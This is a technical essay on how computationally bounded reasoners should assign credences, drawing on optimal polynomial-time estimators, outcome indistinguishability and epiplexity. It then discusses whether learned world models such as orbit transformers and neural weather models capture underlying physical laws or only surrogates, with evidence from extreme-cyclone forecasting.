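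Calibration takes very little work. If a tenth of the digits on a long list are 7s, a reasoner who gives "this digit is a 7" a credence of 0.1 every time is calibrated. But a quick formula might split the list into two halves, with all the 7s in one. The credence should then be 0.2 in that half and 0 in the other, yet a reasoner who misses this and keeps answering 0.1 is still calibrated.

Prime numbers have real patterns of this kind. Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagine a car passing with the licence plate 7614829. A friend who is only guessing says the number isn't prime, and offers to pay 10 to 1 if it is. About 6.3% of numbers this size are prime. Mental arithmetic shows that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide this one, which raises the probability to about 24%. The bet is worth taking because that probability is above 1/11. The taker would still lose, since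 the number is 271 × 28,099.

Four ways of assigning a credence that a number of about this size is prime are all calibrated, but their errors differ. The error is the average squared difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the number is prime and 0 otherwise.

| Work done on each number | Credence that it is prime | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 0.059 |
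| Check divisibility by 2 | 0 or 0.126 | 0.055 |
| Check divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 | 0 or 0.24 | 0.048 |
| Complete test | 0 or 1 | 0 |

### Doing as well as any fast program

Kosoy and Appel turn this comparison into a standard. Let $f(x)$ be the correct answer to question $x$, and let $D_k$ be a probability distribution over questions of size $k$, such as numbers with $k$ digits. A program $P$ that runs in polynomial time is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other polynomial-time program $Q$,

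$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k}\bigl[(P(x)-f(x))^2\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k}\bigl[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\bigr] + \varepsilon(k)$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ shrinks towards zero as the questions get larger. Kosoy and Appel consider several rates at which it might shrink.

Mathematicians have had a polynomial-time test for primality since 2002, so an optimal estimator for primes must be almost perfect. The standard therefore doesn't justify a credence of 24% for the licence plate. That figure is right only for someone limited to mental arithmetic, and "polynomial time" is too coarse to describe that limit.

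Uncertainty remains in questions about one-way functions, which are quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose someone picks a random string $x$, publishes $f(x)$ for a one-to-one one-way function $f$, and asks whether $x$ has an odd number of 1s in a randomly chosen set of positions. Only one $x$ produces the published value, so that value determines the answer. Yet Kosoy and Appel prove that a credence of 0.5 every time is optimal. Their proof relies on Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin's theorem that any fast program guessing these answers noticeably better than chance could be used to reconstruct $x$.

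An equivalent way to state the standard, up to a change in the size of the errors, is that no efficient test should find a pattern in the reasoner's mistakes. An opponent sees the question and the reasoner's credence, and outputs a number $S$ between −1 and 1 that predicts whether the credence is too high or too low. The reasoner passes if the average of $(P-f)S$ is close to zero for every fast opponent. If the average were instead some number $c$, the reasoner could subtract $cS$ from each credence, which would change the average squared error by

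$$-2c\,\mathbb{E}[(P-f)S] + c^2\,\mathbb{E}[S^2] \le -2c^2 + c^2 = -c^2$$

An opponent who achieves 0.1 therefore shows the reasoner how to reduce its error by at least 0.01. Calibration is a special case in which the opponent outputs 1 when the credence is in some range and 0 otherwise. Traders test logical inductors in a similar way, and Christiano and colleagues wanted heuristic estimators to be unable to predict their own errors.

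Kosoy and Appel prove that optimal estimators exist for any class of questions if the estimator may use a short string of advice for each size of question. The advice is the best short program for questions of that size, and the proof doesn't help anyone find it. A second, more practical theorem applies when a fast program can generate random questions together with their answers, or with estimates that are right on average. For example, if the question is whether a large number's smaller prime factor ends in a 7, the program can choose two primes and multiply them, which gives it both the number and the answer without any factorising.

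The estimator generates a set of such examples, runs every program up to a certain length on them for a limited time, and uses the program with the smallest squared error. With a time limit of $K$ steps, it needs about $(\log K)^2$ examples and tries programs of about $\log K$ bits, so the search takes polynomial time. But for a detailed storm simulation, the only obvious way to produce even one question with its answer is to run the simulation.

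### Correcting predictions until no test can find a fault

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) develops a closely related standard for predictions about people. Suppose a program predicts each patient's chance of surviving for five years. A medical board receives patients' files, each with an outcome attached. The outcomes are either real or drawn at random using the program's probabilities. The program meets the standard if the board can't tell which kind it has received.

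For a test $A$, write $o_i^*$ for patient $i$'s real outcome and $\tilde{o}_i$ for the simulated one. Outcome indistinguishability requires that, for every test in some collection,

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(i,o_i^*)=1] - \Pr[A(i,\tilde{o}_i)=1]\bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

The real outcomes don't have to be random. If half the patients were certain to survive and half certain to die, but no efficient observer could tell them apart, a prediction of 0.5 for everyone would pass.

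If the tests can also use each patient's predicted probability, the standard is equivalent to multicalibration, apart from small changes in the tests and tolerances. A multicalibrated predictor is calibrated overall and within every group in some large collection. A predictor that gives every number a 0.063 probability of being prime is calibrated overall but not among the even numbers.

An algorithm can reach this standard by repeatedly correcting its predictions. It starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone, then repeatedly looks for a test that its predictions fail. Let $\delta(i) = A(i,1) - A(i,0)$, which is 1, 0 or −1 depending on how patient $i$'s outcome affects the test's verdict. The algorithm adds $\varepsilon\,\delta(i)$ to each prediction if the test accepts real outcomes too often compared with simulated ones, and subtracts it if the test accepts them too rarely. By the same algebra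 as before, each correction reduces the average squared distance from the true probabilities by at least $\varepsilon^2$. That distance starts at no more than 1/4, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the algorithm needs at most 25 corrections, however complicated the process behind the outcomes.

Each correction adds a test to the predictor, so if the tests are circuits of size $s$, the finished predictor has size about $s/\varepsilon^2$. Finding a test that fails may take much longer, because the simplest method is to try every test in the collection.

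The computation required rises steeply if tests can also query the predictor about other patients. Each new predictor then contains a copy of the previous one for every query. With two queries per test and 25 corrections, that could mean $2^{25}$ copies, or about 34 million. If tests can also read the predictor's code, Dwork and colleagues' bound on its size is doubly exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$.

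Some of this computation is unavoidable, because a test can make use of the predictor's own answers. If the predictor answers easy questions correctly, the test can combine several of those answers to check a slightly harder one. To pass, the predictor must then get the harder questions right too, and further tests can build on those. Dwork and colleagues use this to construct cases in which passing a set of quick tests is nearly as hard as computing the true answers. Their proof assumes that no algorithm is much faster than known ones at counting groups of $k$ mutually connected points in a network.

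### Knowing the process but not the likelihoods

A predictor that passes these tests may still not give a Bayesian what they need after seeing a particular piece of evidence. Liu's decision maker knows how a signal arises but not its likelihoods, and how hard the decision is depends on the guarantee required.

Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and the right decision about an umbrella is worth 10 while the wrong one is worth 6. Someone who ignores all signals and always carries an umbrella gets at least 60% of the best possible payoff whatever the weather, and 80% on average. Liu's theorems imply that no fast method can guarantee anything better for every possible process that generates the signals.

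| Guarantee | When a fast method exists | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The best choice after every signal | Only if one action is best in every state, which isn't true here | P ≠ PP: no fast algorithm can always tell whether a circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs |
| A share $c$ of the best expected payoff after every signal | Only if $c \le 0.6$ | P ≠ NP |
| A share $c$ of the best average payoff over all signals | Only if $c \le 0.8$ | BPP ≠ SZK: no fast randomised algorithm can always tell whether two random processes give nearly the same outputs or almost entirely different ones |

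Estimating the likelihoods by simulation makes the last task feasible if there are few possible signals. With 20 possible signals, about 12,000 simulations of each state are enough, by Liu's formula, to get 95% of the best average payoff with 99% confidence. The number of simulations needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible signals. But a record of 100 yes-or-no observations has $2^{100}$ possible values, so simulations would almost never reproduce the record a scientist has.

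Sampling can't guarantee accuracy for every signal, even when there are only two. One of them might have a probability of $2^{-300}$ in rain and zero in dry weather. Anyone who saw it should be certain of rain, but no feasible number of simulations would produce it. It is still unknown whether a fast method without randomness can do well on average when there are few signals.

### A hypothesis the reasoner knows exactly but can't use

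One-way functions provide an extreme case of this problem. Formally, a function $f$ is one-way if it is quick to compute and, for every fast randomised program $A$, the probability

$$\Pr_x\bigl[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)\bigr]$$

shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in the length of $x$. The standard candidate is the multiplication of two large primes. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ.

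Cryptographers can turn any one-way function into a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose a reasoner sees a million bits and has a credence of 0.5 that they are coin flips and 0.5 that they came from a particular generator with a random 256-bit seed.

The reasoner knows the second hypothesis completely and could run it instantly from any given seed. If it is true, a logically omniscient reasoner would be nearly certain of it after 276 bits. Some seed produces those bits, so their likelihood is at least $2^{-256}$, compared with $2^{-276}$ for coin flips, and the odds favor the second hypothesis by at least a million to one. But computing the likelihood means checking up to $2^{256}$ seeds.

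By the standard of optimal estimation, a bounded reasoner should keep its prior credence in the generator. It should not lower that credence because the hypothesis is hard to check, or raise it to what the exact likelihood would justify. A fast program's credences will have almost the same distribution whether the bits came from the generator or from coins, since otherwise the program could distinguish the two. Its average squared error therefore can't be noticeably below 0.25, the error from answering 0.5 every time. If someone later reveals a seed that reproduces all million bits, the reasoner can check it at once and become almost certain that the bits came from the generator.

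Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove that a fast reasoner who predicts a one-way function correctly must violate Bayes' rule. Suppose $x$ is a random string of $n$ bits and $f$ rearranges the set of all such strings, so every output $y$ also has a probability of $2^{-n}$. The reasoner can easily compute that the correct output has a probability of 1 given $x$. Bayes' rule then requires

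$$P(x \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,P(x)}{P(y)} = \frac{1 \times 2^{-n}}{2^{-n}} = 1$$

for the true $x$. A reasoner who could draw from these credences would recover $x$ from $y$, which is what a one-way function makes infeasible. Perfect coherence between predictions and inferences is therefore too much to ask of a bounded reasoner, even about a rule it knows.

### How much structure a limited observer can extract

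Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity to measure how much of the structure in data a reasoner with limited computation can learn. For data $X$ and a time limit $T$, consider every program $P$ that assigns probabilities within the limit, and choose the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 1/P(X)\bigr]$$

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is its expected log loss on the data. The best program's length is the epiplexity, and its expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how random the data look to this observer.

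A million bits from the generator contain only 256 bits of true randomness, but their time-bounded entropy for a polynomial-time observer is almost a million bits. Their epiplexity is close to a small constant, because such an observer can do no better than a short program that treats them as coin flips. Data that repeat 0101 have little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity.

In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the last row of a cellular automaton from its first. Each row had 64 cells, each either on or off, and a fixed rule updated the row 48 times. A cell's next state depended only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity from how much information the networks absorbed during training.

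| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reached the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | High | Low |
| 54 | Kept improving slowly with more computation | Medium | High |

All three rules are equally short, and an ordinary program can apply any of them 48 times to 64 cells with only 3,072 cell updates, far less computation than it takes to train a network. Under the definition itself, all three datasets should therefore have almost no entropy and little epiplexity at this level of computation. The measurements show what these networks could learn, and that a learner can treat data as noise even when a rule a few lines long would have predicted all of it. Finzi and colleagues allow for versions of the definition restricted to models that a particular training method can reach.

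### Whether these standards apply to a single hypothesis

All these standards average over many questions, but a scientist often cares about one theory or one forecast. The number on the licence plate belongs to several classes: numbers of its size, of which 6.3% are prime; those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, of which 24% are prime; and multiples of 271, of which almost none are. An average over a class doesn't determine which class the scientist should use for this number.

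Suppose there is only one yes-or-no question of each size. An optimal estimator has to do almost as well as a program that always answers 1 and a program that always answers 0. For each size, one of those programs is exactly right, so the estimator's error must approach zero as the size grows. If the questions are too hard for that, no optimal estimator exists without advice.

Dwork and colleagues reply that observations can't support a stronger standard. Even if every patient has a true probability of survival, we can't tell from the outcomes what it is, or even whether it is always 0 or 1. They argue that if no efficient test can refute a model, trying to recover nature's true law from observations is futile. Kosoy and Appel also limit how much reasonable credences can differ, by proving that any two optimal estimators for the same questions have a small average squared difference. If that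 average is 0.0001, for example, the estimators differ by more than 0.1 on at most 1% of the questions.

The reply is convincing when the evidence consists of observations, but people also rely on arguments. Christiano and colleagues consider the number of primes between $e^N$ and $e^N + 1000N$, where $N$ is a billion. The prime number theorem suggests about 1,000, and they are confident that the number lies between 500 and 2,000, although proving this may be infeasible. Their confidence comes from an argument about this particular interval, not from a record of similar guesses. A standard for single cases would need a rule for when such an argument is good enough, and nobody has yet found a general one.

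The standards are more useful for the likelihoods of scientific theories than for credences in them. Kosoy and Appel see a strong case for giving a probability to "7614829 is prime", which a calculation of known length can settle. They find it much less clear that "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability, since nobody knows how long it would take to settle. A calculation of known length can also settle what a theory predicts for Thursday's storm. The theory makes many such predictions, so a reasoner can check the probabilities it uses for them as a group.

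The checks have to cover groups of predictions as well as single ones. In the example of the intricate machine that drops balls, 0.5 may be a calibrated probability for each drop, but a test that compares ten drops from the same position will quickly show that their outcomes always agree. Dwork and colleagues define versions of their standard in which tests take several cases at once.

Small probabilities are a weak point here, as they are for logical induction. If a theory gives a rare observation a probability of 0.001 and the reasoner estimates 0.00001, the odds between that theory and a rival will be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But the squared error is only about one in a million, and a test with a tolerance of 0.01 won't detect the mistake. Kosoy and Appel note that a logarithmic measure of error might help but would create other difficulties.

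## What this means for learned world models

An agent's world model is the part that predicts how its environment behaves. Today this is often a neural network that learns from examples, with no list of hypotheses or stated credence in, say, Newton's laws. But training strengthens the internal computations that predict well and weakens the others, which resembles updating on evidence. A law that the network can't run within its limits makes no predictions during training, so training doesn't strengthen it. The network instead learns a surrogate, a model that needs less computation and is used in place of the law.

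### How training resembles updating on evidence

During training, a computer runs the network on examples, measures the error of its predictions and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. As a simplification, suppose that the network contains several routines, and that its forecast $p$ is the average of their probabilities $p_i$ with weights $w_i$. Suppose also that each weight is proportional to $e^{a_i}$, where $a_i$ is a parameter. After an observation, Bayes' rule would multiply $w_i$ by $p_i/p$. If the error is log loss (here with natural logarithms), a training step of size $\eta$ instead changes the parameter by

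$$\Delta a_i = \eta\,w_i\left(\frac{p_i}{p} - 1\right)$$

Both rules favour routines that gave the outcome a higher probability than the average. But a routine that can't finish in time supplies no $p_i$, so no training step can favour it. Most networks do a fixed amount of arithmetic for each prediction. A transformer with 100 million parameters, the usual design for language models, does roughly 200 million multiplications and additions per prediction. No such network could follow every molecule in a glass of water. Under the abstention rule, a hypothesis that misses a deadline keeps its weight. A network has no equivalent way to keep a law it never ran, because training uses the parameters for whatever reduces the error.

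The analogy also fails for laws that the network can run. Because the training step is proportional to $w_i$, a routine with a small weight grows slowly however well it predicts. Suppose a routine starts with a weight of 0.001 and gives each outcome that occurs a probability of 0.9, while the rest of the network gives it 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, the routine's weight passes one half after 12 observations. With training steps of size 0.1, this takes about 6,400. Training may also go over the same examples many times, whereas a Bayesian counts each observation once. Finally, training produces a single set of parameters, not credences over many hypotheses.

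A network too small to run the true law also lacks realizability, which guarantees that a Bayesian's predictions converge to the true probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls this property a grain of truth. At best, such a network approaches the surrogate with the lowest average error on its training data, and rare conditions hardly affect that average. If a surrogate incurs 10 extra bits of loss in one case in a million, correcting it lowers the average loss by only 0.00001 bits per prediction.

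### Short laws and fast programs

Paul Christiano, who helped propose heuristic estimators, contrasts a learner that prefers simple programs, however long they take to run, with one restricted to programs that its own computer can run. The first should favour the laws of physics, which are short. The second will probably favour something else, such as a program that works out which features of the world matter for a prediction and uses only those. That program may predict best within the limit, but its success is no reason to think that the world works the same way.

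Neural networks are closer to the second case. The speed prior gradually reduces a hypothesis's weight as its running time increases, but a network has a strict limit on the arithmetic it can do for each prediction. It also has millions of parameters, so it can store a long list of special rules but can't carry out a long calculation from a short law. In familiar conditions, a good surrogate and the law give nearly the same forecasts, so researchers have to test the network on something new to find out which it has learned.

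### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran such a test on simulated planets. They generated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each body's next position. Its mean squared error a hundred steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

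Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further on a small number of examples of a new quantity, the gravitational force on a planet. Someone who had worked out Newton's law from the orbits would need very few examples to predict the rest. When they gave the network 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, its other predictions were poor. In a larger experiment, they used a program to find the formula that best described the network's force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. Newton's law is

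$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The program found a different wrong formula for each sample. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance has no effect. The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times from a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Part of this test was harder than it looks, because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which the network could hardly have inferred from the positions. A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. For our solar system, they rescaled each planet's forces so that its mass made no difference. In the larger experiment, they included two known forces from every test orbit in the further training. They also trained another network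 on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its formula was wrong too.

Computing the force between two bodies takes only a few operations, so the amount of computation doesn't explain these failures. More likely, the network could predict the orbits without the law. Kepler predicted orbits accurately from their elliptical shape before Newton explained them with a force, and training doesn't favor a law over a surrogate that predicts the same positions. If a law also takes a lot of computation, that is a further obstacle to learning it.

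Results from the board game Othello support this explanation. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always chose a legal next move. When Vafa and colleagues further trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right. It had learned enough about the board to predict moves, which was all its original training rewarded.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

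An agent may need to know more than a network that only predicts the next item in a sequence. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other. It also assumes that at least two actions are available and that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes.

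The agent must also be competent. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, or choices between such sequences, and its chance of achieving each goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $P$ is the true probability of some transition, anyone who can observe what the agent does when given different goals can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

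The method has the agent choose between two incompatible goals, such as making a door open at most 30 times in 100 attempts or making it open more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so we can roughly estimate how often the door opens by changing the number 30 until the agent's choice switches.

Suppose the agent handles sequences of 101 sub-goals and is always at least 90% as successful as the best possible agent. The estimate for a transition with a probability of 0.5 is then within 0.075 of the true value. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error can be as large as 0.0047, so the agent may treat a rare event as impossible or as more than five times too likely. To guarantee an error of at most 10% of that probability, the agent would have to handle sequences of about 220,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent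 concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any transition probabilities.

The method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents completely failed at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything.

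The theorem doesn't conflict with the orbit study, because the two use different definitions of a world model. Richens and colleagues require only accurate transition probabilities, which a surrogate can supply. Vafa and colleagues' transformer also predicted positions accurately, but it failed when they asked for a quantity that depends on the underlying law. But the theorem does set a limit on surrogates. An agent can't be reliably competent at long tasks in an environment too complicated for it to learn good approximations of the transition probabilities.

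### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting provides the most direct evidence on learned surrogates for physics simulations that take a lot of computation. Neural weather models learn from decades of past weather, and once trained they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best physics-based models. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one of these models, FourCastNet, could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data.

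The researchers used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. From the data for 1979 to 2015, the researchers removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly corresponds to cyclones of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the samples, so they also trained a version with a random quarter removed instead, keeping the strong cyclones. Two more versions each excluded strong cyclones from only one ocean region. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, for a total of 25 networks including those trained on the full data. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

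| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong cyclones | About as good |
| All strong tropical cyclones | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in one ocean region | Less accurate there, but many storms fell well below 970 hPa |

The network trained without strong cyclones predicted that a cyclone would weaken if the cyclone was already stronger than any in its training data when the forecast began. The usual tests would not have revealed this problem, because the network was as good as the full version at forecasting ordinary weather and the paths of cyclones. Training on strong cyclones from another ocean helped. The training data already included storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help, and they get their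 energy from temperature differences between air masses.

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, October 2026) found the same pattern in rainfall. It examined the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, which dropped 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 km square. The training data for that area contained at most 33 mm, yet two neural models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted over 50 mm five days ahead. To find out how, the researchers retrained GraphCast after capping the rainfall of similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm, although they had not changed the Dubai data. GraphCast had therefore learned about heavy rain from storms elsewhere rather than extrapolating from weaker storms in Dubai.

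*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three neural models with HRES, the leading European physics-based model, on about 249,000 local heat, cold and wind records from 2020. The neural models were mostly better on weather overall, but HRES was better on the records at almost every forecast length. The neural models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit, while HRES's errors grew much less.

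These neural models each produced a single forecast, which tends to smooth out extremes. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested newer models that produce an ensemble of many possible forecasts. One, FGN, predicted location better than the European physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, but it still underestimated the peak winds.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for neural models. Alet and colleagues trained a related model on past weather and records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Its five-day forecasts of a cyclone's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the same European system. It also predicted wind speeds better than HAFS, a high-resolution American model built for cyclones. Alet and colleagues conclude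 that their results are evidence against the view that machine learning performs poorly on extreme events.

That conclusion is justified for the strongest cyclones of recent years, and it suggests that much of the earlier weakness came from training data that understated peak winds. But the new model learned from records that include many very strong cyclones, so its success doesn't show that it could forecast a cyclone stronger than any in those records. Sun and colleagues tested this kind of forecast in 2025.

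### Keeping an expensive law in play

**Hybrid models.** A designer can build part of a law into a network. NeuralGCM combines a physics-based solver for large-scale air flow with neural networks for smaller processes such as clouds. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Pablo Lemos and others built Newton's laws of motion into a network, trained it on orbits, and recovered the law of gravity. Training can't raise or lower the credence of a built-in law, but that law can help others gain credence, as the laws of motion did for gravity. The network still has to compute whatever is built in, so molecular physics can enter a weather model only through simpler equations for air flow. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown whether hybrids forecast unseen extremes better. They also doubted that adding physical constraints would be enough. A known balance between wind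 and pressure failed near the centres of FourCastNet's cyclones, but it failed about as badly in the version trained on strong cyclones.

**Occasional runs of the full model.** A surrogate can also help researchers decide which slow simulations to run. Suppose a physics-based climate model produces a certain extreme storm once in 100,000 simulated seasons. Instead of simulating them all, researchers can start 1,000 runs, use the surrogate to quickly estimate which are most likely to produce the storm, keep the top tenth, continue ten slightly altered copies of each, and repeat. Five such selections reach events with a probability of about $10^{-5}$, using a few thousand partial runs. A poor estimate wastes computing time, but the physics-based model still generates every storm, and the researchers can correct the probabilities to account for the selection. *AI-boosted rare event sampling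 to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines a neural surrogate with a climate model in this way.

Each finished run provides a prediction from the physics-based model, so researchers can raise or lower their credence in the model by comparing its predictions with observations. Sun and colleagues also suggest adding the simulated storms to a neural network's training data. The network would then learn what the physics implies for conditions that nobody has observed, although it would still not represent the equations.

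A language model can reason over many steps, or write and run a program, to derive consequences of a law that it could not compute in a single step. If a derived consequence matches a known fact, the law can gain credence, as general relativity did in 1915. Vafa and colleagues tested three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on five simulated solar systems. For each system, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor, although all three had learned from text that describes Newton's law. The sample was small and newer models have replaced all three, so this is weak evidence about what current systems can derive. Even with longer reasoning, a model can derive only those consequences of the physics that take a feasible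 amount of computation, which rules out simulating a storm molecule by molecule.

**A network that samples explanations.** The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes training a network to approximate the posterior over explanations of the data. Richens and colleagues list the proposal among those that aim for a passive predictor in place of an agent. The explanations are explicit theories, which can be short even if working out their consequences takes a very large network. In a simplified version of one method from Bengio's research group, the network proposes a theory $T$ with probability $q(T)$, and training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of

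$$\log Z + \log q(T) = \log P(T) + \log P(D \mid T)$$

where $D$ is the data and $Z$ is a constant that the network also learns. If the two sides are equal for every theory, $q$ is exactly the posterior.

This scheme assigns prior credence even to a theory that takes too much compute to evaluate, because the prior doesn't depend on running time. But training also needs the likelihood $P(D \mid T)$, which another network has to estimate if it can't be computed. The theory can therefore gain credence without being computed, but how much it gains depends on that estimate. The case for the proposal is mainly theoretical, and the errors that Kucharský and colleagues found in neural estimates of marginal likelihoods are a reason for caution.

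### Whether an accurate surrogate is enough

Some researchers think a world model doesn't need the underlying law. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. For forecasting a storm's path, a fast, accurate surrogate is more useful than exact equations that nobody can solve in time. Others, including Vafa and colleagues, look for a model that has learned the deeper structure, because such a model could be applied to new kinds of question after a few examples, as Newton's theory was.

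The two views predict similar results when conditions are new in one place but familiar in another. A surrogate that has learned how a type of storm behaves should forecast it wherever it occurs, and the Dubai forecasts fit this. The views differ about conditions unlike any in the training data. If the law is necessary, a surrogate's errors should grow as conditions move further from that data, while a model that solves the physical equations should lose less accuracy. The experiment without strong cyclones and the comparison on record-breaking weather both support this prediction. Defenders of surrogates can reply that better training data will leave fewer such conditions, and the improvement in cyclone forecasts between 2025 and 2026 supports them.

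Physics-based weather models are also surrogates, with coarse grids and rough formulas for clouds, so the choice is less stark than it seems. They predict record-breaking weather better because their equations still apply when winds exceed previous records. A neural surrogate could share this advantage if it learned relationships that also hold in those conditions. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the link between strong winds and low pressure was almost as strong in FGN's forecasts as in its training data, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.88, even though the forecast winds were too weak. They caution that this doesn't show that FGN learned the physical mechanism.

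Repeating the 2025 experiment on Alet and colleagues' model would be a good test of the two views. If the model still forecast Category 5 cyclones accurately after training without any strong ones, a surrogate would have extrapolated without built-in equations. If its predicted intensities stopped near that of the strongest cyclone in its training data, forecasters would have good reason to keep running physics-based models alongside it, even though those models are less accurate on most days.
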